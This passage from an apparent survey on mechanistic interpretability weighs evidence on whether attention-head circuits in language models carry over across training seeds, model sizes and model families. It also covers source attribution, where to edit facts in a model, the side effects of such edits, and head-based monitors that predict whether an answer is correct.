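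Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, separate claims about an artifact, a particular trained model, from claims about the procedure that produced it. To support claims about the procedure, they released 25 BERT models that differ only in starting weights and the order of the training data. They also give a method for estimating the uncertainty of an average result, which repeatedly draws models and test examples at random, with replacement, and recalculates the average each time. A study of one model can't use this method to estimate how much a result varies between training runs, because every draw returns the same model, and adding more prompts doesn't help.

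If all nine seeds in a study have some feature, the 95% lower confidence bound on the share of seeds that have it is still only 72%, because at any lower share, all nine would have it less than 5% of the time. For a single model, the bound is 5%. Averaging across seeds can also mislead. If a head forms in layer 3 in half of the seeds and in layer 4 in the other half, the average layer of 3.5 does not describe any of them.

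Comparing models that differ only in their random seed is the least demanding test of whether a claim generalises. A claim that fails this test can't hold for language models in general, but passing shows only that it holds for the narrowest population of models. Trott accepts this limit on the previous-token experiment, and argues that if generalisation is possible at all, researchers should be able to show it in the easiest case.

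Wider populations of models are hard to sample because most models come without alternative seeds, and because companies and laboratories build models for their own purposes, so the available ones aren't representative of possible ones. Trott concedes both points but replies that the question is hard but still important, and that Pythia and OLMo 2 already allow some of the work. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, add that mechanistic research is impossible on closed models, and that even published weights are sometimes not enough without the training data or code. Circuit studies therefore can't sample many of the most widely used models.

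### Whether the question matters

Trott agrees that someone who wants to understand a single model can ignore all this. But much of the field, Trott replies, hopes to find circuits that recur across models, partly because the work would be far more manageable if researchers didn't have to start over with each new model.

If software can find the circuit in any new model, people might not need to predict it from an old one. Results from He and colleagues partly support this. In seven models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, they confirmed 220 of 223 claims that a given number of heads is sufficient, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. But these claims don't cover what the heads do, which people still mostly work out by hand. Trott also argues that a large catalogue of circuits would need a vocabulary for saying which entries are alike.

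In response to the objection that function alone settles whether two circuits are the same, Trott grants that function is probably the only axis strictly required, but defends the other four as further evidence and as a way of describing differences. If two circuits do the same job but appear at different times in training, the difference in timing may be evidence of what produced them. Whether two circuits share a function also depends on how finely a researcher defines it. All ten Pythia runs can pick the right name, so they share a function in the broadest sense. Whether they share a mechanism depends on whether the definition includes the number of heads, the role of each and the signal that passes between them.

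## From small models to large ones

Two direct tests of whether a circuit carries over to other models seem to disagree. Tigges and colleagues found the same IOI algorithm in Pythia models of very different sizes. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, found that three models of about the same size rely on different kinds of heads for the same task. Both tested Pythia 1B, so some of the disagreement must come from their methods.

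### The IOI algorithm across the Pythia models

The Pythia models are useful for studying the effect of scale because they share a design and training text. Tigges and colleagues looked for circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many points over 300 billion tokens of training. The four tasks were IOI, the year task, choosing "he" or "she" for a named person, and matching a verb to its subject. By the end of training, all but the smallest model did about equally well on these tasks.

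The heads in the circuits kept changing during training. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Head 5.9, the main head for continuing sequences such as "11, 12", lost that role towards the end, just as head 11.0 took it over. The model's performance stayed about the same throughout.

To find out whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads, Tigges and colleagues assigned roles afresh at each checkpoint and used path patching to calculate three shares:

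1. Of all heads' direct effect on the answer, the share due to name movers and copy suppression heads.
2. Of all heads' effect on the name movers, the share due to S-inhibition heads.
3. Of all heads' effect on the S-inhibition heads, the share due to induction and duplicate-token heads.

If a model switched to another algorithm, heads without a known role would take over and at least one share would fall. In the models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, no share fell sharply. The first stayed above 70%, and the others were generally above 50%. This is the best evidence that a circuit's organisation carries over to larger models, because the test allows the individual heads and their number to change.

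At a share of 50%, heads with no known role supply the other half of the effect, and two models with that share could differ completely in that half. The tests for assigning roles were also lenient, and stricter ones would have given lower shares. To count as a name mover, a head had to reproduce a name among its top five outputs only 10% of the time, whereas the name movers in GPT-2 small do so over 95% of the time. For the third share, a head needed only an above-average score for induction or for attending to duplicates.

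Some roles also differed between models. Pythia-160M's circuit had no duplicate-token heads, although the larger models' circuits did. Copy suppression heads appear in both GPT-2 small and Pythia but have opposite effects on the task. They lower the right name's score in GPT-2 small, but in Pythia they mostly lower the wrong name's score, because the wrong name occurs more often in the prompt.

Larger models tended to have larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the number of components was 0.9 for the year task, 0.72 for IOI and verb agreement, and 0.6 for pronouns. With only six Pythia models in this range, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, so only the year task gives firm evidence of growth. Tigges and colleagues think larger models have more heads in the same roles, rather than heads with narrower roles.

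They also point out two limits on their conclusions. All the models come from one family, and the tasks are easy enough for small models to do. Harder tasks might allow a greater variety of algorithms.

### Kinds of heads that recur

A single kind of head may carry over more widely than a whole circuit. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, looked for heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "1" into "2". Their test uses only the model's weights. They pass a token through the first MLP block and then through the head, as if the head attended to that token alone, and calculate which tokens the head's output favours:

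scores = U · W · MLP₀(e)

Here e is the vector for "Monday", W determines what the head carries over, and U is the matrix that produces the logits. The head passes the test for "Monday" if "Tuesday" scores higher than every other day. A successor head passes the test for more than half of the tokens in eight lists, which include numbers, days, months and letters.

Gould and colleagues found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. A head is very unlikely to pass the test by chance, since it has to pick one number out of 200. But the numbers from 1 to 200 make up about two thirds of the listed tokens, so a head that increments only numerals could pass. Gould and colleagues also plotted the scores for each list separately for three of the models.

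Other evidence besides the scores also points to a common mechanism. In Pythia-1.4B, Gould and colleagues found ten features that represent the last digit of a token's position in its list. The feature for 2 is active on "2", "32", "second" and "February". A simple classifier trained on numerals gave the right last digit for 94 of 102 tokens from the other lists. When they replaced the feature for 5 in "fifth" with the feature for 7, the head favoured "eighth". When they raised a token's value in this way, the head gave the expected successor in 89% of cases for numbers in the twenties and 53% for months, but the method failed for days and letters. Gould and colleagues report similar representations in other models.

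The same head also has other functions. Gould and colleagues measured how much Pythia-1.4B's successor head improved predictions on ordinary text, and incrementing accounted for only 38% of the improvement. Some of the rest came from acronyms, such as predicting "MT" after "Microsoft Test Manager (". Finding a successor head in another model therefore doesn't mean that it has all the same functions.

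*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) adds a causal test of induction heads. Xu found three to six induction heads in every model tested, from 51 million to 7 billion parameters, and reports that removing them did more damage than removing random heads from the same layers. The evidence is weak for the three largest models, which completed only 1% to 5% of the synthetic test sequences correctly even with all their heads intact.

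*Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that what it calls retrieval-transition heads also appear in models with 32 and 42 billion parameters. It plots the 50 highest-scoring heads in each model. Any model would have 50 highest-scoring heads, so the plots alone don't show that these heads have the same function in each model.

### Broader functions and smaller effects

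Even when a larger model has heads of the same kind, they may do more than those in a small model. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) studied how Pythia models disambiguate words such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They measured the distance between a model's vectors for a word in two sentences and compared it with people's ratings of how related the two meanings were. Distances from the 14-million-parameter model explained 15% of the variation in ratings, and those from the 410-million-parameter model explained 52%.

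In both models, heads that attend from the ambiguous word to the clarifying word developed early in training, at about the time performance improved. Rivière and Trott then changed the sentences. When they wrote "friendly sort of lamb", one of the two main heads in the 14M model attended to "of" instead of "friendly", so it had apparently been attending to the previous word all along. When the clarifying word was a verb or a noun instead of an adjective, mostly different heads attended to it. But the 410M model had several heads that attended to the clarifying word in all of these versions.

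The 14M model uses narrow, position-based heads for this task, but the 410M model does not, so a researcher who had studied only the 14M model could have drawn the wrong conclusion about Pythia models in general. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of size from that of ability, though, because the 14M model does the task so poorly that it may lack the general mechanism.

The heads in the 410M model best fit the description "finds the clarifying word", but removing them had the least effect. Rivière and Trott set the query and key weights of the chosen heads to zero, so that they could no longer select where to attend, and did the same to control heads in the same layers. The extra loss from ablating the chosen heads was about 30 times smaller in the 410M model than in the model with 24 heads, and in the 410M model's final layers it was no different from the loss with the controls ablated.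 Each head is a much smaller part of the 410M model, which has 384 heads.

Effects continue to spread across more heads as models get much larger. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) examines how a model's earlier yes-or-no answer influences its next answer. In the smallest models, copying the outputs of the ten highest-scoring heads from a conversation where the earlier answer was "yes" into one where it was "no" transferred the whole influence. The share was 41% to 79% in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and 28% to 40% in those with 70 to 72 billion. Ten random heads transferred at most 10%. Ten heads are 0.2% of a model with 5,120, so the effect is still highly concentrated even at 28%. But ten heads account for less than half of it in the largest models, so a researcher who studied only those ten would miss most of the mechanism.

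### Three models with different main causes

The strongest evidence against transfer comes from models of similar size. Xu compared Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its MLP blocks consists of 64 smaller networks and uses only eight of them for each token, so the model uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters at a time. Pythia was also trained on different text from the other two.

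Xu chose heads by their attention patterns. For IOI, one group attended to the previous token and another showed the induction pattern. A third group (the "name movers") attended from the last position more to "Mary" than to "John", and a fourth (the "S-inhibition" heads) attended from there more to "John". Xu replaced each group's outputs with their averages and measured how often the right name was still the model's top prediction. For the last two groups, Xu also removed five random heads from the same layers as a baseline, and repeated this ten times. The table gives the change in percentage points, with the average for the random heads in brackets.

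| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name mover | +7 (+2.7) | −17 (−9.6) | −18 (−0.5) |
| S-inhibition | −33 (−4.4) | −32 (−6.6) | +1 (−10.6) |
| Accuracy before removal | 90% | 88% | 59% |

The main cause is different in each model: previous-token heads in Pythia, S-inhibition heads in OLMo and name movers in OLMoE. The difference is hardest to dismiss in the first row, where removing the same kind of head nearly destroys the ability in Pythia but improves accuracy in the other two models. Xu does not tabulate random controls for this row, but removing Pythia's previous-token heads left its accuracy on the year task unchanged, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the 82-point drop.

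The other tasks were the year task, continuing a sequence such as days of the week, and a memory task ("Anna lives in Paris. Tom lives in Rome. Anna lives in"). On the year task, removing five heads that attend to the starting year lowered Pythia's accuracy by 69 points, while removing random heads did not lower it. No removal had much effect on OLMo's accuracy on this task. The five heads chosen for the sequence task in OLMo were all in layer 0, where removing almost anything greatly lowers accuracy. Removing those five lowered accuracy by 81 points, but removing five random heads from the same layer also lowered it by 58 points on average.

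The memory task shows that attention patterns can be very misleading. When Xu removed the five Pythia heads that seemed to look up the right city, accuracy rose from 49% to 86%. Each of the five was harmful on its own, and four attend mainly to the first token of the text. Filtering out heads of this type produced a set that was necessary in Pythia, but the same filter removed the heads that mattered in OLMo. Xu recommends testing each selected head separately.

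Xu concludes that no two of the 12 combinations of task and model have the same main cause with an effect of comparable size. This wording overstates the result, because effects nearly always differ in size and different tasks should have different causes anyway. Previous-token heads are the main cause in five of the 12 combinations. These include the memory task in both OLMo and OLMoE, where the effects of −32 and −38 points look fairly comparable. Comparing models on the same task is more informative. Of the 12 such pairs, only OLMo and OLMoE on the memory task clearly agree, which still counts against carrying a circuit from one model to another.

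Xu tested only one training run of each model, so the results do not establish why the models differ. In the companion paper, Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model six times to remember a code word, and the important heads differed between runs. In one run, removing four heads in layer 0 cut accuracy from 84% to 15%, while removing all 32 heads in the last two layers had little effect. In another run, removing four heads in those last two layers cut accuracy from 53% to 27%. Some of the variation between the three larger models could also come from differences between training runs.

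### Two accounts of Pythia 1B

According to Tigges and colleagues, name movers and copy suppression heads account for most of the attention heads' direct effect on IOI in Pythia. In Xu's experiment, Pythia 1B did slightly better without its name movers. Since the model is the same, the difference must come from how the two studies chose heads or measured their effects.

Xu chose name movers by attention alone, so the group might include negative heads, which have similar attention patterns. Xu also describes OLMo's "S-inhibition" heads as lowering the wrong name's logit, which sounds more like copy suppression. Copy suppression heads in Pythia attend to the repeated name, as S-inhibition heads do, but they lower its logit directly instead of changing where the name movers attend. The two studies may therefore be using different names for some of the same heads.

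The rest of the model can also compensate for ablated heads. Removing the name movers raised Pythia's accuracy by 7 points, and removing the S-inhibition heads lowered it by 33. Removing both groups lowered it by 53 points, to 37.6%, rather than the 26 points expected if the effects added up. The logit difference went from 4.00 to −0.47, slightly in favour of "John". This suggests that each group partly makes up for the loss of the other. It also shows that Pythia needs late heads of the kind that Tigges and colleagues identified, although neither group looked like the main cause by itself.

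Xu interprets the result as evidence of two redundant routes to the answer, one through early previous-token heads and one through the late heads. Another possibility is a single chain in which the late heads depend on the early heads' output. Removing either set of heads would then ruin the answer, so the size of the damage doesn't show which set is the "main" mechanism. If the routes were fully redundant, the late heads should have preserved the answer when Xu removed the previous-token heads, but they did not. Path patching from the early heads to the late ones would help distinguish the two explanations.

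The comparison with OLMoE depends on the metric. Removing its S-inhibition heads left accuracy unchanged but cut the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95, which lowered the odds in favour of "Mary" over "John" from about 52:1 to 2.6:1. Accuracy stayed the same because "Mary" was still the top word about as often. OLMoE's usual errors on this task are words that aren't names, which the logit difference doesn't measure. Xu points out the discrepancy and recommends reporting both measures. By logit difference, the measure Wang and colleagues used, S-inhibition heads matter greatly in OLMoE, and they also had a clear effect in the other two models. The three models are therefore more alike than their different "main causes" suggest.

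### Baselines that do not match

Xu also says that GPT-2 small cannot do IOI. The model Xu calls "GPT-2 124M" gave the right name as its top prediction on 13% of prompts and preferred it to the wrong name on only 57%. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small preferred the right name on 99.3% of prompts, with a logit difference of 3.56 between the two names. A change of wording is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

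The likely explanation is that these are different models. In the companion paper, "GPT-2 124M" is a model with GPT-2's design that someone other than OpenAI trained on a newer collection of web text. The IOI study doesn't specify which model it used. Either way, its claim that the ability becomes reliable only at about 1 billion parameters is wrong, since ten runs of Pythia-160M chose the right name on 91% to 99% of prompts in He and colleagues' experiments.

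A second conflict concerns Pythia. Xu reports a logit difference of 4.00 for Pythia 1B. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, reports 0.29 for Pythia-160M, 0.41 for Pythia-1.4B and 0.55 for Pythia-6.9B. A difference of 4.00 means odds of about 55 to 1 in favour of the right name, while 0.41 means only 1.5 to 1. The studies used different sets of IOI sentences, but it would be surprising if that alone caused a tenfold difference between models of nearly the same size. Until someone finds the cause, Venkatesh's Pythia results are hard to interpret, because a circuit for a preference this weak may not be the one other researchers have studied.

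### Attention design as an explanation

Venkatesh argues that a model's attention design affects its circuits more than the model's size does. In standard attention, every head has its own queries, keys and values. In grouped-query attention, several heads keep separate queries but share one set of keys and values, known as a key-value head, which saves memory when the model is running. If a model has 28 query heads and 4 key-value heads in each layer, 7 query heads share each key-value head.

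Pythia uses standard attention and Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention. Venkatesh removed heads from each model, starting with the most important, and counted how many removals it took to cut its performance by 80%. The tasks were IOI, continuing a repeated random sequence, and recalling facts that all the models in a family know.

| Model | Query heads per key-value head | IOI | Repeated sequence | Facts |
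|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1 | 5 | over 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1 | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1 | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

At face value, the circuits in Qwen2.5 are far more concentrated than those in Pythia, and its 7-billion-parameter model is easier to study than a much smaller Pythia model. If this held for grouped-query attention in general, it would make interpretability work easier, because many large models use this kind of attention.

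But a single removal can disable more heads in Qwen than in Pythia. Venkatesh explains that removing a key-value head disables all the query heads that share it. The five top-scoring IOI heads in each Qwen model are neighbours in a single layer, as one would expect if they share one key-value head. The single removal for IOI may therefore disable six or seven query heads, compared with two to five in Pythia. Counted in query heads, the Qwen circuits are no more concentrated than Pythia's on this task. This difference is too small to explain the gap on factual recall.

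Another reason for doubt is that the most important heads for both IOI and facts in the two larger Qwen models are in layer 0. Every later layer depends on layer 0's output, so removing a key-value head there could harm almost any task. Venkatesh's controls can't rule this out because they removed heads from other layers. The fair control would be to remove another key-value head in layer 0, and Xu's result for OLMo shows how much damage removing random heads from that layer can do. General damage might also explain why removing the top head made the two smaller Qwen models favour the wrong name, though that effect looks more specific. The wrong name appears twice in the prompt, so a damaged model might simply favour the more frequent name.

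Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training method, and that isolating the effect of grouped-query attention would require matched models with and without it. The factual recall prompts differed too, with Pythia completing sentences and Qwen answering questions. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the paper reports one removal for factual recall in its table and eight in its text. The evidence supports a difference between Pythia and Qwen2.5, but the cause could be grouped-query attention or any of the other differences between the models and prompts.

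Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) partly tested the idea in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*. They gave six models questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?", and each model got at least 98% right. They then patched each head's output from "Yes" prompts into prompts with the numbers swapped. The table shows how much of the difference the three best heads in each model restored.

| Model | Best head | Second | Third |
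|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Bhardia and colleagues conclude that the Qwen models share a circuit in which one or two heads in a middle or late layer produce the "greater than" signal. They base this partly on plots of the two directions in which the residual stream varies most. In the Qwen models, the "Yes" and "No" prompts formed separate groups only after the layer containing the best heads. In Llama and Gemma, the groups were separate before that layer, so the best heads in those models seem to pass on an existing signal.

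Llama and Gemma also use grouped-query attention, which counts against the idea that this design is enough to concentrate a circuit. Gemma is the stronger evidence, because none of its heads stands out. Llama's best head stands out from its second-best more clearly than Qwen2.5-7B's does, so the claim that Llama's computation is more spread out depends on the plots. A plot of two directions can also miss information in the others, so the signal could exist earlier in the Qwen models too.

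### Same algorithm, different heads

Models may share an algorithm and differ only in which heads carry it out, which would reconcile these results. This explanation fits the Pythia results well, since the heads change during training while the shares of the known roles stay high. It also fits the similar circuits in four Qwen models from two generations. Both pieces of evidence come from within a family, where the models have similar designs and training. The clearest failures are between families, even at the same size. So far, changing family seems to be a greater obstacle than changing size, at least over the few billion parameters these comparisons cover.

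The idea could also explain part of Xu's result. If OLMo relies on duplicate-token heads, which don't need previous-token heads, it could follow the same three steps as GPT-2 small, but Xu did not test for duplicate-token heads on IOI. Pythia 1B is harder to explain this way. It depends on its previous-token heads but loses only one point without its induction heads, even though previous-token heads only feed induction heads in the original circuit.

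An algorithm can also be described so loosely that no result could contradict it. Any model that answers "Mary" must somehow distinguish the name that occurs once from the name that occurs twice. Saying that two models share an algorithm should imply more than this, for example that reversing the position signal from the S-inhibition heads makes both choose "John", as it does in GPT-2 small. Tigges and colleagues tested something close to this in Pythia by removing the position information and checking that the name movers attended less to the right name. Xu did no comparable test in OLMo or OLMoE, so it is unknown whether those models use the same algorithm.

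Xu advises researchers to work out the circuit again in each new model, starting from the full list of candidate head types. Tigges and colleagues think small models can sometimes provide insights into larger ones. These views are compatible if researchers use a small model's circuit as a source of hypotheses about the larger model and test each head's role there causally. This works only if the small model can do the task. Among the Chinchilla models, only the 70-billion-parameter version could pick the right letter in multiple-choice questions, so there was no smaller Chinchilla circuit to start from.

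## Whether head-level findings hold up on realistic tasks and in interventions

An incomplete explanation of a narrow task can still be useful for diagnosing an error, changing what a model does, or monitoring a model in use. A diagnosis has to identify what produced one particular answer. An edit has to work without disturbing other behaviour, but it need not act where the original behaviour came from. A monitor only has to correlate with the event it is meant to detect, but the correlation has to hold on inputs and model versions that nobody checked in advance.

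### Tracing an answer to its source

In extractive question answering, a model answers a question with words copied from a document in its prompt. Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025), in *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, looked for the circuit behind this in Phi-3, Vicuna-7B, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B. They paired 1,000 factual questions with passages in which they had changed the answer. One passage places the mountain Vinson Massif in Africa instead of Antarctica, so a model that answers "Africa" must have used the passage. In a second version, they replaced the answer with a dash, so the model had to rely on its memory.

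They then copied components' outputs from runs on unrelated passages and measured the direct effect on the answer. In the three smaller models, patching about ten heads together reduced the average probability of the passage's answer to below 5%. Answers from memory depended on more than 30 heads. The list of heads was stable. In Llama-3-8B, 200 prompts identified the same 14 heads as the full 1,000, and prompts about countries, capitals and languages identified 14, 13 and 12 of these heads respectively, and no others.

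Ablating this circuit cut Llama-3-8B's accuracy on NQ-Swap, a set of questions with altered passages, from 84% to 12%. The heads may not account for the whole drop, because the circuit also contains four MLP blocks, and patching the last of these alone nearly removed the answer. In Llama-3-8B, 6 of the 14 passage heads are also among the 83 memory heads, where about one would be expected by chance, although Basu and colleagues describe the passage and memory circuits as having little overlap.

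The practical result is a source-attribution tool that uses a single head and needs no extra run of the model. In each model, at least one head in the circuit attends sharply to the answer in the passage (head 18.30 in Vicuna, head 52.19 in Llama-3-70B). For each token of the answer, the tool picks the sentence that receives this head's highest attention weight, then ranks the selected sentences.

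Basu and colleagues tested it on Natural Questions, NQ-Swap and HotPotQA against four baselines. Two of these ask the model for its source, either along with the answer or in a second run. Another picks the sentence most similar to the answer according to a separate language model, and the last uses gradients. The single head did better than these baselines, with an F1 score about 20% higher on the simpler HotPotQA questions. F1 combines the share of selected text that is correct with the share of correct text that the tool selects, on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores were lower on questions that combine several parts of the document:

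| Reasoning steps | F1, Vicuna-7B | F1, Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.43 |

On yes-or-no questions F1 was only 0.14, as one might expect of a head that finds words to copy, but it rose to 0.48 when the prompt asked the model to include supporting words from the document. In Llama-3-70B, the tool stayed accurate as the passage grew longer.

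A more serious limitation is that the head still attends to the answer's place in the passage when the model answers from memory. Its attention can show where the passage gives an answer, but not whether the model used it, which matters to anyone worried about invented answers. Basu and colleagues took advantage of this by adding to the prompt the sentence that the head selects, which improved accuracy by up to 9%. In another intervention, they multiplied the strongest attention score in the passage by ten for every head in three layers of the circuit, and the model then answered from the passage on 92% of the questions it had been answering from memory.

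The tool is good evidence that a head found on artificial prompts can be useful on realistic ones, even in a large model. It is weaker evidence that circuit analysis is the way to find such a head. The causal search narrowed the candidates from 1,024 heads to 14 in Llama-3-8B, but the baselines don't include trying every head on examples with known sources and keeping the best.

### Explaining failures on ordinary benchmarks

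In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to diagnose failures on four common benchmarks by explaining why the model preferred a wrong token to a right one. They mostly studied Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Using a relative of RelP, they attributed the difference between the two tokens' logits to the words of the prompt and the states of the residual stream. They did not score heads, so the study tests whether attribution helps with realistic errors, not whether heads are the right unit of analysis.

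| Benchmark | What it tests | Average input, tokens | Failures | Usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | following instructions | 54 | 265 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | long tasks with tools | 12,374 | 300 | 17.0% |
| MATH | mathematics | 116 | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | programming | 169 | 270 | 19.6% |

Tan and colleagues could use a failure only if they found the first token that went wrong and a replacement that put the model back on course. The wrong token also had to lead by more than 1 in logit difference. Overall, only about a fifth of the failures met these conditions. On every benchmark except EvalPlus, the main obstacle was the lack of a working replacement, which ruled out about two thirds of the failures on IFEval and GAIA2. The excluded failures probably include errors that build up over several steps, because these may not come from a single wrong token.

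In a closer analysis of 57 usable cases from IFEval, MATH and EvalPlus, attribution to the prompt's words was informative in 34 but not in the other 23. Some of the 23 became clearer when the researchers traced the scores from layer to layer, but many of the mathematical errors did not. For instance, one model calculating 1.0175 to the power of 20 had written "1.4" and then chose "0" instead of "1" as the next digit. If the 57 cases are typical, attribution to the prompt's words gives an informative account of about one failure in eight.

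The informative cases usually showed a model giving too little weight to a relevant word. When asked for a travel plan without commas, the 0.6-billion-parameter model used a comma anyway, and the word "commas" in the instruction had not counted against that choice. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the word did count against using a comma. Judging whether attribution explains a failure is partly subjective. Before discussing their definitions, two annotators agreed in 71% of IFEval cases, 50% of MATH cases and 47% of EvalPlus cases. After the discussion, they agreed in 88% of EvalPlus cases.

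An intervention gives somewhat firmer support. In each of 60 failures, masking the highest-scoring words moved the model off its wrong token. This took an average of 1.7 words, compared with 3.7 when words were ranked by plain gradients. But masking can also change an answer by damaging the prompt, and Tan and colleagues did not compare these results with masking random words.

They also found that the scores changed most in the last six to eight of the model's 28 layers, and they recommend applying corrections there. This assumes that the best place to fix an error is where the method locates it.

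### Where to edit a fact

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested that assumption for facts. They located each fact with causal tracing, a form of denoising. They added random noise to the subject of a prompt such as "Paris is located in", restored the clean outputs of five neighbouring MLP blocks, and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned. They edited the facts mainly with ROME, the method from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), which changes the weights of one MLP block so that the model gives a new, false answer.

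The experiment used 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters and 28 layers. For each fact, Hase and colleagues edited different layers in turn and calculated

rewrite score = (P(new answer) after − P(new answer) before) / (1 − P(new answer) before)

Layers with a larger tracing effect did not generally have higher scores, as they should if tracing showed where to edit. At layer 6, the usual layer for ROME, the correlation between tracing effect and score across facts was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in the score, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

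These percentages exaggerate the contrast. ROME's average score exceeded 96% at every layer tested except the last, so tracing had almost no variation to predict. But Hase and colleagues found much the same with other editing methods, other measures of success and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the edit copied the tracing set-up by making the model give the true answer to a prompt with a noised subject.

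One objection is that tracing shows where the model carries a fact on its way to the answer, not where an edit would best change that answer. Hase and colleagues accept this and do not regard their result as evidence that tracing is wrong. Since all layers add to the same stream, an edit in one layer may override what several others contribute. If so, a successful edit is also no evidence that the fact was stored in that layer, although many studies have used edits to confirm such claims.

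Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same problem with heads. They started from an earlier method that makes Alpaca-7B more truthful by adding a fixed vector to the outputs of 16 of its 1,024 heads, chosen because their activity best separates true from false answers. Fixed vectors worked much better on these heads than on random ones. Wang and Veitch then trained the best possible edit for a given set of heads. On the selected heads, it worked about as well as fine-tuning the attention output weights in every layer. But trained edits to 16 random heads often worked just as well, as did edits to a single head for 5 of the 24 heads they tried, so the edit's success on the selected heads is not strong evidence that truthfulness is located there.

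The heads were selected by correlation rather than by a causal test, so this result does not show that patching scores are equally uninformative. Selection also clearly helped with the simpler edit. But a trained edit can produce the behaviour from many places in the model, so its success is weak evidence about the head it acts on.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) partly answers this by distinguishing components that retrieve a fact from later ones that put it into the required output format. Edits to the later components can fail when the question or answer takes another form, and further training can restore the fact. Edits to the retrieving components were more robust. Locating a mechanism may therefore matter more for removing knowledge permanently than for changing one answer. However, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) judged in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* that earlier work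 had not tested rigorously enough whether localised unlearning can remove the target knowledge while preserving the rest.

### Side effects of edits

An edit can change the intended fact and also damage other answers. The usual check uses CounterFact, the dataset released with ROME, to test the edited model on similar subjects whose answers should stay the same. It measures how often the model still rates the true answer above the newly inserted one. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, made the check harder by putting the edited statement before each question. For example, after an edit that changed the Louvre's location to Rome, mentioning the Louvre also led GPT-2 medium to complete "Obama was born in" with "Rome".

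| Model | Edit | Original check | With the edited statement first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | none | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| | ROME | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| | fine-tuning one layer | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| GPT-2 XL | none | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| | ROME | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| | MEMIT | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| | fine-tuning one layer | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| GPT-J | none | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| | ROME | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| | MEMIT | 0.82 | 0.40 |
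| | fine-tuning one layer | 0.79 | 0.54 |

MEMIT is a version of ROME that spreads the change over several layers. The harder check also lowers the scores of unedited models, so it is fairest to compare each edited model with its own unedited version. In GPT-J, ROME lowers the score by 4 points on the original check and by 30 on the harder one. Simple fine-tuning of one layer has fewer side effects on the harder check in all three models, although the edit carries over less well to rewordings of the fact.

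These edits change the weights of MLP blocks, not heads, so the numbers don't apply directly to removing a head. But ROME changes only one matrix in the model. Removing a whole component circuit is a far larger intervention, and Li and Subramani found that it often harms other tasks as much as the circuit's own task.

### What a head-based monitor would need

An operator might want a warning whenever a certain head shows a pattern that usually accompanies wrong answers. The warning would have to work on new topics, on longer prompts, after fine-tuning, and on any model that replaces the current one. The model should also be unable to produce the monitored behaviour without that head. Wang and Veitch doubt that locating a behaviour makes it possible to monitor, since changes in unrelated parts of the model can produce the same behaviour.

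Researchers have tested the first requirement most directly. Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, predict whether an answer is correct from how widely each head spreads its attention:

spread = 1 − Σ A(t,j)², summed over the positions j that token t can attend to

A head that attends to a single token has a spread of 0, and one that divides its attention equally among ten tokens has a spread of 0.9. The spread also measures how easily a small change in the attention scores would shift the weights. The idea is that training settles the attention patterns behind well-learned facts, so diffuse attention suggests a less reliable answer. During the training of OLMo-2-1B, the spread fell more on examples that the model was learning, but only by 0.0035.

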